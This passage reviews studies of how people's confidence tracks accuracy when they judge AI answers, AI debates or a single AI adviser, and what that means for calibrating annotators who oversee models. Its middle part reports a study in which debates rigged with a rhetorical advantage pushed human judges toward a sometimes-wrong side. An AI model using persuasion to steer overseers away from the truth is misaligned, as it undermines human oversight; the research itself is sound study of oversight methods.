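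Reading both sides made people less inclined to adopt the AI's answer, and they were right more often when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy was similar, at 73% for those who read both sides and 69% for the others. But the people who read both sides had worse final Brier scores, 0.376 compared with 0.329. (These are probably on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. On the scale used here, someone who was right 73% of the time would score only 0.27 even if they claimed to be certain of every answer.)

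Recchia and colleagues explain that the people who had not read both sides trusted the AI more, and that trust was usually warranted. They warn that the result may not hold where the AI is less reliable. Reading both sides therefore seems to protect people from an unreliable AI but also to make them doubt a reliable one too much.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read answers from OpenAI's GPT-4, which were again right 75% of the time, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. After the research, they were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Half of the freelancers also had a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, but it did not make them more accurate.

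### Does confidence follow prior belief or the truth?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people who started with a false belief. Each of the 507 participants judged only one dispute, so none had practised on earlier ones.

The disputes covered ten scientific and technical subjects. In one dispute, people first said whether they thought humans had built aircraft able to fly at the speed of sound. They then chose between two more specific statements about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy.

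| Human judges, before → after | People | Correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 62% → 70% | 55 → 66 |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20% → 44% | 61 → 70 |
| One adviser, true general belief | 48 | 60% → 58% | 58 → 73 |
| One adviser, false general belief | 32 | 38% → 34% | 57 → 74 |

Before the debate, people with a false general belief were slightly more confident than the others, although they were right only a third as often. The debate raised both groups' confidence by similar amounts. Among people with a false belief, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 41 points to 25, but only because more of them were right. An observer who compared the two groups' average confidence would have trusted the less accurate group both before and after the debate.

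With a single adviser, average confidence rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly. This agrees with Rahman and colleagues' result, though the subjects and the AI were different.

Confidence was more useful for comparing individual judgments made after a debate. About 61% of these judgments were right overall, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75 and 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85. Judges in this last group were still overconfident by 10 points or more, and keeping only that group meant discarding almost three quarters of the data.

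Carro and colleagues also sorted the judges into 72 groups of three and compared a plain majority vote with one weighted by confidence. After the debate, the plain vote was right in 62.5% of groups and the weighted vote in 65.3%, a difference of two groups. Before the debate, the weighted vote had also been right in two more groups than the plain vote. Debate improved the judges' answers, but there is no sign that it made weighting by confidence more useful.

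After some participants discussed the dispute with one another, their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% to 62.2%). This is another reason to record people's confidence before they talk.

Debate does not always steer people towards the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. The researchers had altered most of the debates to give one side a rhetorical advantage. This shifted judgments towards the favoured side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, and that side was sometimes wrong.

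AI judges' results differed from people's. Carro and colleagues instructed another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either the true or the false general belief and then judge the same debates. After the debate, it was right 93% of the time with the true belief and 8% of the time with the false one, but its average confidence was nearly the same, at 82 with the true belief and 80 with the false. Its confidence was therefore almost useless for telling the two cases apart. This may be partly because the model was following an instruction to argue from a certain point of view. Even without that instruction, its accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after the debates, while its confidence fell by only about one point.

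### How well people judge themselves after using AI

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI assistance raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated those scores by about 4 points.

A larger experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), found no clear effect. It asked 704 people to predict their scores out of six on a final test. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points on average, and those who had worked with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53, but the differences between the experiment's five conditions could easily be due to chance. The same was true of discrimination. The area under the type 2 ROC curve was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, but six questions per person give only a rough estimate.

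Choosing to ask an AI for help may affect how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. In one study in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence was less closely related to accuracy among people who had requested AI advice. In another, simply seeing the advice had no such effect. The paper suggests that the problem comes from people's own decisions to rely on the AI. But people who ask for advice may differ from those who don't, for example by being less able to tell what they know. Each participant answered questions about only four events, so the study could not measure any one person's calibration well.

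People may also copy the AI's confidence directly. In a randomised experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that this change could last after the AI was removed. The change worsened most users' calibration. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect with overconfident human partners, whose influence also carried over to later tasks.

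### Using a record from unassisted work

A developer might have annotators answer test questions alone, measure how over- or underconfident they are, and apply the correction when they later work with an AI. This can make their calibration worse. In the figures from Bowman and colleagues, people working alone were underconfident by about 3 points on the exams and 11 on the stories, so the developer would raise their confidence by those amounts. But with the AI's help, they were already overconfident by 5 points on the exams, and the correction would increase this to 8. On the stories, it would turn an underconfidence of 2 points into an overconfidence of 9.

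The correction would fail in the same way for the people who questioned a single adviser in the study by Carro and colleagues. Their confidence was 6 points above their accuracy beforehand and 25 points above it afterwards, so subtracting 6 points would remove only about a quarter of their later overconfidence.

These are group averages, so they cannot show whether the annotators who are most overconfident alone are also the most overconfident with help. If they are, an unassisted record could still help a developer compare annotators with one another, though not estimate how often their assisted answers were right. But help may change which annotators are most overconfident. An annotator who is cautious alone might accept whatever the AI says, while a more confident colleague might argue with it.

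Developers therefore need to test annotators while they use the AI, and the AI has to be wrong about as often on the test as in real work. Suppose annotators say they are 80% sure whenever they follow the AI. If the AI is right on half of the test questions, the developer will learn to treat this 80% as 50%. If the AI is right 95% of the time in real work, the corrected figure will be far too low. Developers also need to repeat the test after changing the model, since annotators might keep stating the same confidence in answers that had become more or less reliable.

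An unassisted rating is still worth collecting for each item. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both asked for an answer and a confidence rating before the AI gave any advice. These first answers are often less accurate, but they don't contain mistakes that several annotators share because the same AI misled them. A developer who keeps the ratings from before and after the advice can also see when an annotator became more confident only because the AI agreed.
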